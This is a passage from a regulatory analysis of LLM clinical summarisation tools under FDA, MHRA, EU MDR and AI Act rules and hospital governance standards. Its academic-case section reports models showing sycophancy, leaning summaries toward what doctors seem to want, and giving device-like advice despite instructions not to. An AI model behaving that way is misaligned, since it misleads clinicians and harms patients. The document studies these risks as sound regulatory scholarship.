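The most relevant new example in 2026 is software that reads a radiologist's findings, proposes a summary for the report and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation from clinical guidelines. The FDA intends to use enforcement discretion for this software if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text. It would not do so if the software analysed the scan itself, or if the recommendation used information that nobody could trace to well-understood and accepted sources. Covington read this as an opportunity for generative documentation tools, but noted that the FDA's view of the full range of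 such tools remains unclear.

The MHRA treats a similar product, its Example 9, as a device and leaves open whether showing the software's reasoning would change that. In the United States, showing the reasoning would greatly help such a product avoid device review.

Language models have difficulty meeting the requirement for accepted sources because a model that suggests a diagnosis from its training text cannot reliably identify the source. Makers can reduce the problem by retrieving the text of a guideline and giving it to the model. *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* reports that this makes output easier to verify and reduces hallucinations, but that models remained less accurate and less safe than experts in common decisions about high blood pressure.

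### The four versions under American law

Version A, the plain draft, is probably not a device, though it is unclear which exclusion applies. If the FDA regards drafting clinical documents as administrative support, the maker doesn't have to show anything more. Otherwise the tool must qualify as decision support, which includes meeting Criterion 4. The anticoagulant error would not change the answer under either exclusion, because both depend on what the maker intends, as in Britain.

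Version B, which ranks problems and describes trends, is more likely to be exempt from device law in the United States than in Britain. The FDA accepts prioritised lists of tests and treatments, and a ranked list of problems seems milder. Whether the tool can describe trends and stay exempt depends on the data. The three creatinine values from the earlier example, if they came from daily blood tests, look much like the exempt metabolic panel, but hourly oxygen levels do not. A tool for intensive care, where monitors take readings constantly, would therefore be much harder to keep exempt than the same tool for a general ward.

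British and American rules differ most on Version C, which suggests a diagnosis or treatment. In Britain, a version that suggests diagnoses would very likely need outside certification. In the United States, a version could go on sale without any review if it offers several options, shows the guideline behind each and explains how the patient fits that guideline.

A version that gives a single recommendation is harder to classify. After a serious bleed, a doctor might restart the anticoagulant, lower the dose, change the drug or wait. A tool that proposes only restarting would not seem to qualify for enforcement discretion, because more than one option is reasonable. But the FDA does not explain how makers should judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate. The maker will make that judgement first, and the FDA may never review it.

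Letting a doctor check the basis may not help much in the test case either. Version C could cite the correct guideline, apply it correctly and still suggest a dangerous dose, because the summary wrongly lists the drug as current. A doctor who checked only the guideline would not find the error.

Version D is a device because it places orders itself, replacing the clinician's judgement and giving the clinician no chance to review anything before it acts. Martin Makary, who as FDA commissioner announced the 2026 guidance, also said that software that automatically triggers medical interventions needs regulatory review, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026).

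The summarising part of Version D could remain exempt. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must not regulate a non-device function just because the same product also contains a device function, but it may assess how the non-device function affects the device function. If Version D orders drugs based on its own summary, the FDA could examine errors in that summary when it reviews the ordering function, which is more scrutiny than the same summary would get in Version A.

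### Can a clinician check a language model's summary?

The FDA makes four recommendations for meeting Criterion 4, though makers may use other approaches that also allow independent review. It wrote the four with software that gives recommendations in mind, and a summarisation tool could follow them in part.

| What the FDA recommends disclosing | What a summarisation tool could show | What would still be missing |
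|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | That the tool drafts discharge summaries for hospital doctors | Other uses that staff find for it |
| Inputs, their relevance and the quality they need | The types of document and the dates that the tool searches | Relevant documents that it failed to retrieve |
| How the maker developed and validated the algorithm, with the data and results | Error rates on records from named hospitals | The foundation model's training data |
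| Facts about this patient, including missing or corrupted inputs | A link from each sentence to its source, and a warning if a document fails to load | Facts that the model read and left out |

Training data may be the hardest item for makers of hospital tools to supply, because they cannot pass on what a model's vendor withholds. In its advice on reporting studies, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that vendors of commercial models often do not disclose the training data and sometimes do not identify the exact version.

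The FDA can be strict about such gaps. In one of its examples, a maker trained software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA still treats the software as a device, because the clinician cannot tell which inputs it used, whether the maker tested it on separate data or which factors most influenced the recommendation. A summariser built on a commercial foundation model might fail for similar reasons. Its maker could reply that validation on real hospital records tells a doctor more than a description of the training data would. This seems right to me as a matter of substance,

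## The view that condensing a record is clinical interpretation

Some people think that condensing a long record is itself a medical judgement, because a summary has to leave out most of the record, and what it leaves out affects what the next doctor considers. British and American regulators do not treat a plain summary as a medical judgement.

On this view, a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, and checking it for false statements would not reveal the problem. Suppose a tool correctly reports that the hospital stopped a patient's anticoagulant after a bleed, but omits a specialist's note from the following day that advises restarting the drug after two weeks if the bleeding has not returned. The patient's GP reads the summary and does not restart the drug, and the patient later has a stroke.

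Order and wording can have a similar effect. A doctor who first reads that a patient with chest pain has a history of anxiety may suspect a different cause than one who first reads that the patient smokes and had a father who died of a heart attack at 50. Both descriptions could be true of the same patient.

If condensing a record is clinical interpretation, the MHRA's distinction between restating the record and adding to it does not hold, because the reader of a summary sees only the result of the model's choices.

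### The academic case

Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan made an early version of this argument in a viewpoint article that JAMA published online on 29 January 2024. They were concerned that models summarising notes, medications and other patient information had no FDA oversight, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024). They also worried that a model can summarise the same record differently each time. This Week Health's *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy* reports their point that this variation might affect clinicians' decisions.

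Another worry was small errors. In an example from the article, a model added a fever to its summary of a chest X-ray report that mentioned chills and a dry cough. That one wrong word completes the usual picture of pneumonia and could lead a doctor to prescribe antibiotics. The example supports a weaker claim than the one about true sentences, because the fever was a hallucination that a check against the report would have caught.

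The authors made three recommendations, according to EHRIntelligence. First, they wanted standards for summaries to cover more than accuracy and to include stress tests for small but clinically important errors and for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to produce what users seem to want to hear. For example, a doctor who asks for a summary of the evidence for pneumonia may get one that leans towards pneumonia. Second, they wanted clinical testing to measure harms and benefits before these tools became widely available. Third, they asked the FDA to clarify in advance its criteria for tools that allow open-ended prompting, which they considered the "highest-risk—but likely most useful" kind.

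This view does not imply that every summariser is a medical device. The authors expected much of the solution to come from regulatory clarification and voluntary action. They did not measure how much summaries change decisions, and implicitly acknowledged this gap by calling for clinical testing. The 2025 adoption figures show that American hospitals began using the tools before such testing was done.

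Later work focused on how the models answer medical questions. Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023) that chatbots giving medical advice already come under device law. They thought makers would struggle to comply because the models hallucinate and nobody can test the full range of possible answers. Weissman and colleagues (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested GPT-4 and Llama 3, both now old models. Neither had FDA authorisation, but both readily gave the kind of decision support that the FDA treats as a device function. Telling them to stay within the FDA's criteria did not reliably prevent this.

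These papers are strong evidence about summarisers with a free-text box, such as Scout. They are weaker evidence about a tool with a single button that produces a discharge letter, because users cannot ask it a diagnostic question. The argument that such a tool interprets the record clinically depends only on the fact that it selects what to include.

Critics of this view can object that junior doctors also leave things out of every discharge letter they write, and no regulator examines those letters. Supporters can answer that the junior doctor is licensed, has usually met the patient and can explain the choice afterwards. A single product also affects far more patients than a single doctor. In the Dutch hospital every specialty used the same prompt, so if the prompt led the model to omit advice about restarting drugs, for example, it would do so across the whole hospital. Individual doctors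 make more varied mistakes, which colleagues have some chance of noticing. I find this point about scale the more persuasive part of the argument, but it is a reason to test the product and does not by itself show that the testing should fall under device law.

### How EU law defines a device

EU law comes closest to this view. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, defines a medical device by its maker's intended purpose, as British law does, and lists prediction and prognosis among the medical purposes.

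The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together representatives of the member states under a Commission chair, explains how to apply the definition in MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law with binding effect. MDCG sets out five steps:

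1. Is the product software?
2. Is it an accessory to a device, or does it drive or influence one? If so, it follows the rules for that device.
3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, communicate, search simply or compress without loss?
4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose under the MDR's definition?

MDCG's third step exempts compression only if the user can reconstruct the original data exactly, and nobody can reconstruct the record of a hospital stay from its discharge summary. A summariser is therefore not excluded at the third step. It is not excluded at the fourth either, because it works on one patient's record for that patient's care.

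The law and the academic argument diverge at the fifth step. MDCG says that software which processes, analyses, creates or modifies medical information may be a device if a medical purpose governs the creation or modification. It also says that the risk of harm to patients "is not a criterion" for deciding whether software is a device. Supporters therefore have to show that the maker intends the summary for a medical purpose, not just that a bad summary could kill somebody or that summaries influence decisions. They might say that a discharge summary has a medical purpose because it exists so that the next doctor can continue treatment. A maker could answer that its product writes up documents, as word processors do, and MDCG lists word processing among the tasks that have no medical purpose by themselves.

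### The revised guidance and its silence

The European Commission published its revised MDCG 2019-11 guidance on 17 June 2025 (*Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025). Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found no substantive changes but several useful clarifications, including explicit coverage of AI. The MDCG's working draft from May 2025 has more detail, but it still contains the drafters' comments, so some of its examples may have changed before publication.

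In the draft, MDCG narrows the exemption for simple search by excluding software that searches with natural language processing if the search contributes to a medical purpose. This exclusion could cover the retrieval step of a summarisation tool, but only if the tool itself has a medical purpose, so the clarification does not settle much.

Other passages support different conclusions. MDCG lists speech-to-text systems among general communication systems, which are normally not devices, so an AI scribe that only transcribes is probably not covered by the law. A laboratory system that plots results over time, or compares them with limits the user has set, is not a device either. But a module that judges how critical tests are and reorders them using patient data is a device, as is a module in an intensive care record system that provides "additional information that contributes to diagnosis,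 therapy and follow-up". A discharge summary contributes to follow-up, but the MHRA and its critics disagree about whether it provides additional information.

The draft does not mention language-model summaries or cite any national authority's decision on one, so manufacturers get nothing from MDCG comparable to the MHRA's nine examples. National authorities police the market under the MDR, and a German and a Spanish authority could in principle reach different conclusions about the same tool. A hospital buying a summariser in the EU should ask what position its own authority takes and get the supplier's reasoning in writing.

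### What the Court decided in 2017

The closest binding ruling is the Court of Justice's judgment of 7 December 2017 in a case that Snitem, the French medical technology trade body, and Philips France brought against the French government. France required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe. Philips sold such software for intensive care. The software had a CE mark, which lets a device be sold throughout the EU, and Philips argued that France could not add its own requirement.

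The Court held that software is a medical device if one of its functions uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if the software does not act on the patient's body. Software that only archives, collects and transmits data is not a device. Neither is a program that shows a doctor the contraindications from a drug's own instructions without using the patient's data. The Court also held that when only some of a product's modules meet the definition, only those modules need the CE mark.

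A summariser falls between these two extremes. It uses one patient's data, and it does more than archive or transmit. But the Philips software checked the patient's data against a drug the doctor was considering and reported a problem, which is analysis for a plainly medical purpose, whereas a summary that leaves out the bleed doesn't report a problem. The judgment therefore settles Version C, but I don't think either side can rely on it for Version A. The Court was also applying the older device directive, although the idea of a specific medical purpose carried over into the MDR.

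### Rule 11

EU law differs most from British law in how it classifies products that have qualified as devices. The MDR's Rule 11 puts software in Class IIa if it provides information used to make diagnostic or treatment decisions. The class rises to IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it may cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa, or IIb when changes in vital signs could mean immediate danger. All other software is in Class I.

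Very little medical device software seems to be left in Class I. In its draft, MDCG says that the first part of the rule describes all such software in very general terms and therefore generally applies to all of it. The draft's examples of Class I software are an app that helps users conceive and one that turns symbols into speech for people with communication disorders.

Rule 11 closely resembles the academic argument, since it grades software by its effect on decisions. But it applies only to products that are already devices, so it does not make software a device merely because the software informs decisions.

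In 2025 NHS England could require a summariser to have Class I status, which suppliers certify themselves. An EU authority that called the same product a device would normally put it in Class IIa, where a notified body (the EU's equivalent of a British approved body) must assess it. The jump from no device regulation to outside assessment may make authorities and makers reluctant to call a summariser a device.

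Read literally, the rule could go further and put a summary in Class III, alongside artificial heart valves, if it informs a decision that may cause death, such as restarting an anticoagulant after a bleed. MDCG softens this with a table that classifies software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the importance of the information. Software that only informs clinical management stays in Class IIa even when the patient is critically ill, while software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition is in Class III.

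### The four versions under EU law

Every device, including those in Class I, needs a clinical evaluation. MDCG's separate 2020 guidance on evaluating software divides this into three questions: whether the output corresponds to a real clinical condition, whether the software computes it correctly, and whether it gives clinically useful results in the patients and setting the maker intends. The first question makes little sense for a plain summary. Answering the second would mean measuring hallucinations and omissions on real records. Answering the third comes close to the clinical testing that Goodman and colleagues asked for, because the maker would have to show that doctors working from the summary can look after patients properly.

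| Version | Device in the EU? | Likely class | Outside assessment | What the clinical evaluation would need to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drafts the summary | Unsettled | IIa, if a device | Only if a device | Few serious errors or omissions, and safe decisions by doctors who use it |
| B: ranks problems and describes trends | Probably, if it ranks by urgency | IIa, or IIb for dangerous changes in vital signs | Yes, if a device | Also that rankings and trends match specialists' judgement |
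| C: suggests a diagnosis or treatment | Yes | IIa to III, depending on the illness and the suggestion | Yes | Also that the suggestions suit the intended patients |
| D: files and orders on its own | Yes | Probably IIb or III | Yes | Safe performance with no clinician checking first |

Version A is the hard case because existing guidance would support either of two decisions. An EU authority could adopt the MHRA's reasoning almost unchanged, since the British rules derive from an EU directive with a similar definition. It could also decide that choosing what the next doctor needs to know is a medical purpose.

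For Version B, MDCG's laboratory examples suggest a workable line between software that is a device and software that is not. Plotting three creatinine values in date order resembles the laboratory system that is not a device, while putting the kidney problem at the top because it is urgent resembles the module that reorders tests, which is a device. This is close to the position in Britain, except that a tool that counts as a device in the EU has no realistic prospect of being in Class I.

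Version C is almost certainly a device, and MDCG uses an app that calculates anticoagulant doses as an example. Rule 11 covers treatment decisions as well as diagnosis, so it avoids the gap in the British rules, where a version that suggested only doses might fall back into Class I. A version that ranks several options might be in Class IIa. In the draft, MDCG gives that class to software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA gene mutation, because the software only informs the doctor's choice.

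Regulators would also examine the summarising part of Version C. MDCG wants makers to evaluate non-medical functions that a medical function depends on. If the dose suggestion relies on the summary's drug list, the notified body would have reason to ask how often that list is wrong. The American rule only allows this kind of check, whereas MDCG expects it.

Rule 11 is hard to apply to Version D because it covers information that people use to make decisions, while Version D makes the decision itself. Version D would probably still be in a high class under MDCG's table, since ordering treatment is much closer to treating than to informing. For Class III devices, the MDR normally requires a clinical investigation, meaning a study in patients, as well as a review of existing data.

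### The AI Act's extra duties

Device status is also one way an AI system can become high-risk under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates systems by risk. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. In practice, that means devices in Class IIa and above.

All four versions are AI systems under the AI Act, whose definition covers machine-based systems that infer how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" (repeated in MDCG, 2025). But Version A is high-risk only if it is also a medical device. If it is not, its maker's main duty under the Act may be to mark the text as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, though tools that assist with standard editing are exempt.

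*Doctor Chatbot*, a legal article from 2023, examined whether the MDR and the proposed AI Act together left gaps in the regulation of generative medical AI. A summariser could fall into such a gap, because a single decision about its intended purpose can take it out of the scope of premarket review under both laws.

The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of training and test data, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs. Several of these duties overlap with device law. The duty to control data quality adds the most to device law, and it could be difficult for a maker that buys its foundation model from someone else.

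None of this applies to medical devices yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the dates. Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as triage of emergency patients | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
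| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Version B ranks one patient's problems rather than ranking patients against each other, so it would not count as triage and the 2028 date applies.

The delay was partly due to missing standards. A maker that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the matching requirement. According to the latest update of the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postponed demands that Raposo considers excessive without reducing them. Device law already applies, but because of the delay the AI Act's high-risk duties will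 not protect hospital patients from a faulty summariser before August 2028, even if the tool is a device.

### The pending revision of device law

The EU is also revising the MDR, under a proposal the Commission published on 16 December 2025. The proposal's main features are looser classification rules for some devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification, new routes for breakthrough products and more predictable timelines for notified bodies (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). Parliament's health committee kept most of it (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

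National governments agreed their own negotiating position on 8 December. *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports that they want to end routine recertification for most products and simplify the rules for devices that use AI. The change for AI devices could matter as much as the classes, because the 2026 amendments to the AI Act removed overlapping rules for machinery, while makers of medical devices must still comply with both the AI Act and medical device law.

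The Commission wants to relax Rule 11, among others, so that more software can stay in a lower class. The details could change in negotiation. If software that only informs clinicians could start in Class I, a Version A that counted as a device would no longer need a notified body and would leave the AI Act's high-risk category. Authorities might then find it easier to call summarisers devices, because doing so would burden makers less. Patients would gain a registered manufacturer with a duty to monitor its product, but no independent check before sale. Britain's experience of hurried self-certification in 2025 suggests that device status without such a check might offer little assurance.

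TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* welcomes some progress in the reform but warns that the governments' position would mean fewer independent assessments and weaker safety requirements for AI. TÜV-Verband is the association of German testing organisations, so its members have a financial interest in keeping such assessments. The warning is nevertheless accurate for a summariser that dropped from Class IIa to Class I.

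### Would every letter-writing tool become a device?

Suppliers have a serious objection to this view. If selecting information counts as interpretation, any tool that writes a good letter is a medical device, because a good letter is selective. Templates and search boxes also influence what a doctor sees. Showing the latest five notes first reflects a judgement about relevance too, but few people would want a notified body to assess sort order.

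The broadest version of the view covers too much. It treats anything that influences decisions as clinical interpretation, which would include nearly everything in a hospital, even the whiteboard. This is presumably why the Court and MDCG look for a medical purpose instead, and why MDCG rules out risk of harm as the test.

A narrower version of this view is easier to defend. It would count condensing as interpretation only when the software itself decides which facts in a patient's record are clinically important. This would exclude a template that a doctor fills in and a tool that tidies up a dictated letter, because the doctor chose the content. It would also exclude sorting by date, which applies the same rule to every patient whatever the notes contain. It would include a model that condenses several hundred pages into one, because the model decides what is important. Australia's regulator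 includes almost the same condition in its discharge summary example, but has not applied it consistently.

The narrower test would still cover most of the discharge tools that hospitals now want. Under the present Rule 11, each would probably need assessment by a notified body and, from 2028, would have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. Small suppliers might leave the market, and doctors would go back to writing summaries by hand, which also produces errors.

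The test could also reward worse products. A maker could avoid device law by switching selection off and copying long extracts into the letter. The letter would then mention the bleed, but on page six, and the GP might well not read that far. The patient is no safer when the reader misses something than when the software leaves it out, but only the software's omission would concern a device regulator.

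The strength of the objection therefore depends on how burdensome device status is. If it means meeting the Class IIa and AI Act requirements, regulating every tool that selects what goes into a letter looks hard to justify without evidence that the tools often omit things and that doctors miss the omissions. If it means only a simple registration with compulsory error reporting, I think the case for including these tools would be fairly good. The Commission's reform may bring the EU closer to the lighter regime, though the negotiations cover device software as a whole, and summaries are a small part of that.

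## The view that hospitals should govern these tools

Device regulators examine a product before it goes on sale and rely heavily on what its maker says it is for. People who want hospitals to take main responsibility think this misses the source of many errors. They say a summary's safety depends on the record system that feeds the tool, the patients it describes and what staff do with the draft, so a hospital has to test the tool on its own patients and keep checking it, whatever the regulator decides.

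### Why one tool can work in one hospital and fail in another

Suppose two hospitals buy the same version of the discharge tool. In the first, doctors record the decision to stop the anticoagulant in the ward-round note, which the tool retrieves. In the second, they stop the drug on the chart and give the reason in a type of note that the tool does not retrieve. The summary is correct at the first hospital but lists the drug as current at the second. The maker could have tested the tool carefully at the first hospital without finding the problem.

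How well these tools work can depend on the hospital. Epic's tool collects only certain types of note, and the wrong dose totals at Duke came from the way clinicians there describe doses in prose. Patients also differ between hospitals. NHS England warns that scribes may work less well for people with some regional accents, people who speak English as a second language and people with speech disorders. It asks hospitals to confirm that a product works for their patients.

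A tool can also get worse after a successful test. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), explains that the input data can drift and the vendor can update the model. (The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, and CHAI is an alliance of health organisations and technology companies.) Premarket review can't detect faults introduced by later updates.

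These are good reasons for local testing, but weaker reasons for relying on it alone. A hospital that finds a fault can fix its own settings and tell nobody, whereas the manufacturer of a medical device has to investigate problems and report serious incidents to the regulator. Hospitals also usually buy a tool to save time, so the people who judge its safety have a motive to keep it.

### England's safety standards

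In England, two safety standards apply to health IT systems whether or not they are medical devices. DCB0129 is for suppliers and DCB0160 is for the organisations that use their products.

Under DCB0129, the supplier appoints a clinical safety officer and manages the clinical risks of its product from design to delivery. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log as the evidence. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The hazard log tracks each hazard from identification through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring.

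Under DCB0160, the hospital writes its own safety case and hazard log for the system as installed. For the discharge tool, one entry might be "summary lists a stopped drug as current". The cause would be notes that the tool missed, and the possible harm would be a second bleed. The hospital might mitigate this by showing the drug chart beside the draft, and someone would then have to check whether that works.

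Neither standard sets a maximum error rate. A hospital could probably satisfy DCB0160 by listing hallucination as a hazard and clinician review as the mitigation, without measuring how often clinicians catch the errors.

NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards* describes compliance with DCB0129 and DCB0160 as mandatory. But according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies currently have to "have regard to" them, which is a weaker duty. Since July 2025 the law has allowed standards that health bodies must comply with, and since February 2026 it has allowed standards that bind IT suppliers directly. The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, and NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers.

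That revision has started, and a consultation closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England had already held 11 focus groups with suppliers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and they named AI governance as a gap. English hospitals have a duty that fits summarisation tools well in principle, but the participants judged the present means of enforcing compliance to be insufficient.

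### The DTAC form, the scribing guidance and the registry

The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) is a standard form that a manufacturer fills in and a hospital assesses before buying. It covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability (how well systems exchange data) and usability. The clinical safety part relies on the manufacturer's DCB0129 documents. NHS England tells manufacturers in *How Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) works* to keep an up-to-date form for each product version. In February 2026 NHS England introduced a form with 25% fewer questions.

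NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* describes completing DTAC as essential, but the law does not require it. DTAC also excludes general-purpose software used in healthcare. A doctor who pastes notes into an ordinary chatbot may therefore be using a product whose supplier has never completed the form.

Version 3 of NHS England's scribing guidance, published on the same day as the MHRA's guidance, is more specific about what a hospital should do:

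- Before buying, ask the supplier for evidence of accuracy, including rates of errors and omissions found by clinicians.
- Complete the DCB0160 documents and a data protection impact assessment.
- Limit any pilot to four months, and do not use it to avoid the other requirements.
- Train users, and make sure they approve each output before anyone acts on it.
- Audit the notes after launch, and compare the supplier's reported performance with the hospital's own measurements.

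The last item matters most for this view. NHS England wants the hospital to collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, but it does not say how many notes to audit or what result should make a hospital stop using the product. The guidance also covers only scribes. A tool like Epic's, which works from the written record, comes under DTAC and the two safety standards but not clearly under this guidance. Yet its errors may be harder to spot than a scribe's, because a clinician checking a scribe's note has just had the conversation it describes.

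The supplier registry is meant to save hospitals some of this work. To join, a supplier submits its DTAC assessment, evidence of benefit in an NHS setting, a video showing that the product does what the application claims, and a document on performance and monitoring. Case studies count as evidence of benefit. Under the published notice, suppliers do not have to provide a controlled comparison or meet an accuracy threshold.

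NHS England checks that applications to its registry are complete but endorses none of the products. The registry's web page, *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, states that "all assurance and decision-making" sits with the local organisation. The registry listed 19 suppliers at its launch in January 2026 (NHS England, 2026) and 30 by 8 October. A search of the British market in November 2025 found 118 products, so most scribes on sale are probably not on the registry.

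Suppliers also face contradictory instructions on device status. The registry notice, updated on 29 July 2026, still requires Class I status, while the scribing guidance of the same date requires registration with the MHRA only "as applicable". After the July changes, the law firm Bird & Bird advised suppliers that they will generally need device registration to get onto the list. If NHS England enforces the notice as written, a supplier whose product is not a device under the MHRA's guidance cannot properly meet the condition.

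| English rule | Who bears it | Evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 | Supplier | Risk management plan, safety case report, hazard log | Active, under revision |
| DCB0160 | Hospital | Its own safety case, hazard log and monitoring framework | Active, under revision; health bodies must "have regard to" it |
| DTAC | Supplier completes, hospital assesses | Form on five areas, with supporting documents | Expected, not legally required |
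| Scribing guidance, version 3 | Hospital | Impact assessment, training, audits, independent monitoring | Guidance since 29 July 2026 |
| Supplier registry | Suppliers that want a listing | DTAC, case study or report, video, monitoring document | Open to applications |

### The Joint Commission's guidance

American hospitals have no equivalent of DCB0160. The nearest is the guidance the Joint Commission and CHAI released on 17 September 2025. It explicitly covers clinical documentation tools, along with billing and diagnostic software, and has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training.

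The useful parts for a summariser cover buying and monitoring. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will validate it on a representative sample of the hospital's own patients. Afterwards the hospital should name the people responsible, test the tool regularly and report errors to its leaders and the vendor. Hospitals should also report safety events confidentially to an independent body that can look for patterns across institutions. This would partly answer the objection that a hospital learns only from its own mistakes, but reporting is voluntary.

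The guidance bases the amount of monitoring on how close a tool is to decisions about patients. Hospitals should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often, and can check documentation tools periodically. Hospitals therefore face the same argument about whether a summary is paperwork. A committee that classifies the discharge tool as documentation will check it less, although the anticoagulant error could harm a patient under either classification.

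The Joint Commission and CHAI also accept monitoring that the vendor provides, such as a dashboard built into the record system. NHS England insists on independent data, which seems the better rule because a vendor's dashboard can easily count the drafts doctors edited, but somebody has to read the record to count the facts missing from a draft.

The law firm Fenwick explains in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is voluntary. The two organisations planned to follow it with practical playbooks and a voluntary certification programme.

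### The American model card and its removal

Until now, federal rules have helped American hospitals get the information they need to judge some of these tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for health record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the large vendors seek certification. (Medicare is the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65.)

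ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, required developers of certified software to disclose facts about "predictive decision support interventions" and manage their risks. These duties took effect in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, counts 31 required disclosures, or "source attributes", including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, its validation results and how the developer would monitor it. People commonly call these disclosures a model card.

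HTI-1 does not clearly cover every summariser. The rule applies to technology that supports decisions by using a model trained on data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Version C, which suggests a diagnosis or treatment, clearly qualifies. Version A qualifies only if a summary counts as analysis that supports a decision, which is essentially the same dispute as before. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty also applied only when the developer supplied the tool as part of certified software. A hospital that bought a separate scribe from a start-up had no right to a model card under this rule.

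ONC has now abolished the model card requirement, although it dropped many of the other deletions it had proposed. Its HTI-5 proposal would have deleted 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule, released on 26 October 2026, deletes only 14 and revises seven. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes both the disclosures and the risk management duty, including checks for drift in a model's performance. Both requirements end on 28 December 2026.

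ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. The first point is probably right, but according to Nonalgorithmic, most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards were really for the hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams rather than for clinicians. The third point is weak for summarisers in particular, because the FDA does not review tools that fall outside device law.

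A hospital can still ask for the same 31 facts in its contract, and ask again whenever the model changes. Nonalgorithmic recommends this and suggests that hospitals also record the outputs their staff reverse. But a vendor that no longer has to produce the information for everyone may charge for it or refuse to provide it.

### Discrimination, medical records and state law

The anti-discrimination rule that ONC mentioned comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Since May 2025, hospitals and other providers that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A summariser reads notes that mention a patient's age and sex, so the duty plausibly applies if the hospital uses the summary to support clinical decisions.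 The rule does not cover accuracy as such, so a tool that omits one allergy in fifty for every group of patients would not breach it.

The decision-tool rule may also be weakening. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that ends the federal health department's use of disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another without anyone intending it, which is how a language model would usually discriminate. Section 1557 takes its protection against race discrimination from Title VI, so the change could make the decision-tool rule harder to enforce on race. Section 1557's protections for sex, age and disability come from other statutes.

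Medicare's rules on records are older and simpler. A hospital that treats Medicare patients must keep accurate medical records, and the person responsible for a service must authenticate each entry, normally with an electronic signature. The rules apply equally to typed, dictated and generated text. In the anticoagulant case, the hospital would have an inaccurate record that a doctor had authenticated. The rules therefore give hospitals a reason to check drafts, but they don't cover how to choose or test a tool. Version D, which files a summary before any clinician has seen it, would be hard to reconcile with the authentication requirement.

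Texas has gone further with Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025. Practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on a patient's record, must review the records it creates to the Texas Medical Board's standard and tell patients that they use AI. The law clearly covers Version C, but it is less certain to cover a plain summary, since writing one is not obviously a diagnostic purpose.

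Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, a hospital, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to a patient about their clinical information must state that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice is unnecessary if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. A Californian hospital that uses AI to generate discharge summaries for patients can therefore either review each one or label it without checking whether the instructions are right.

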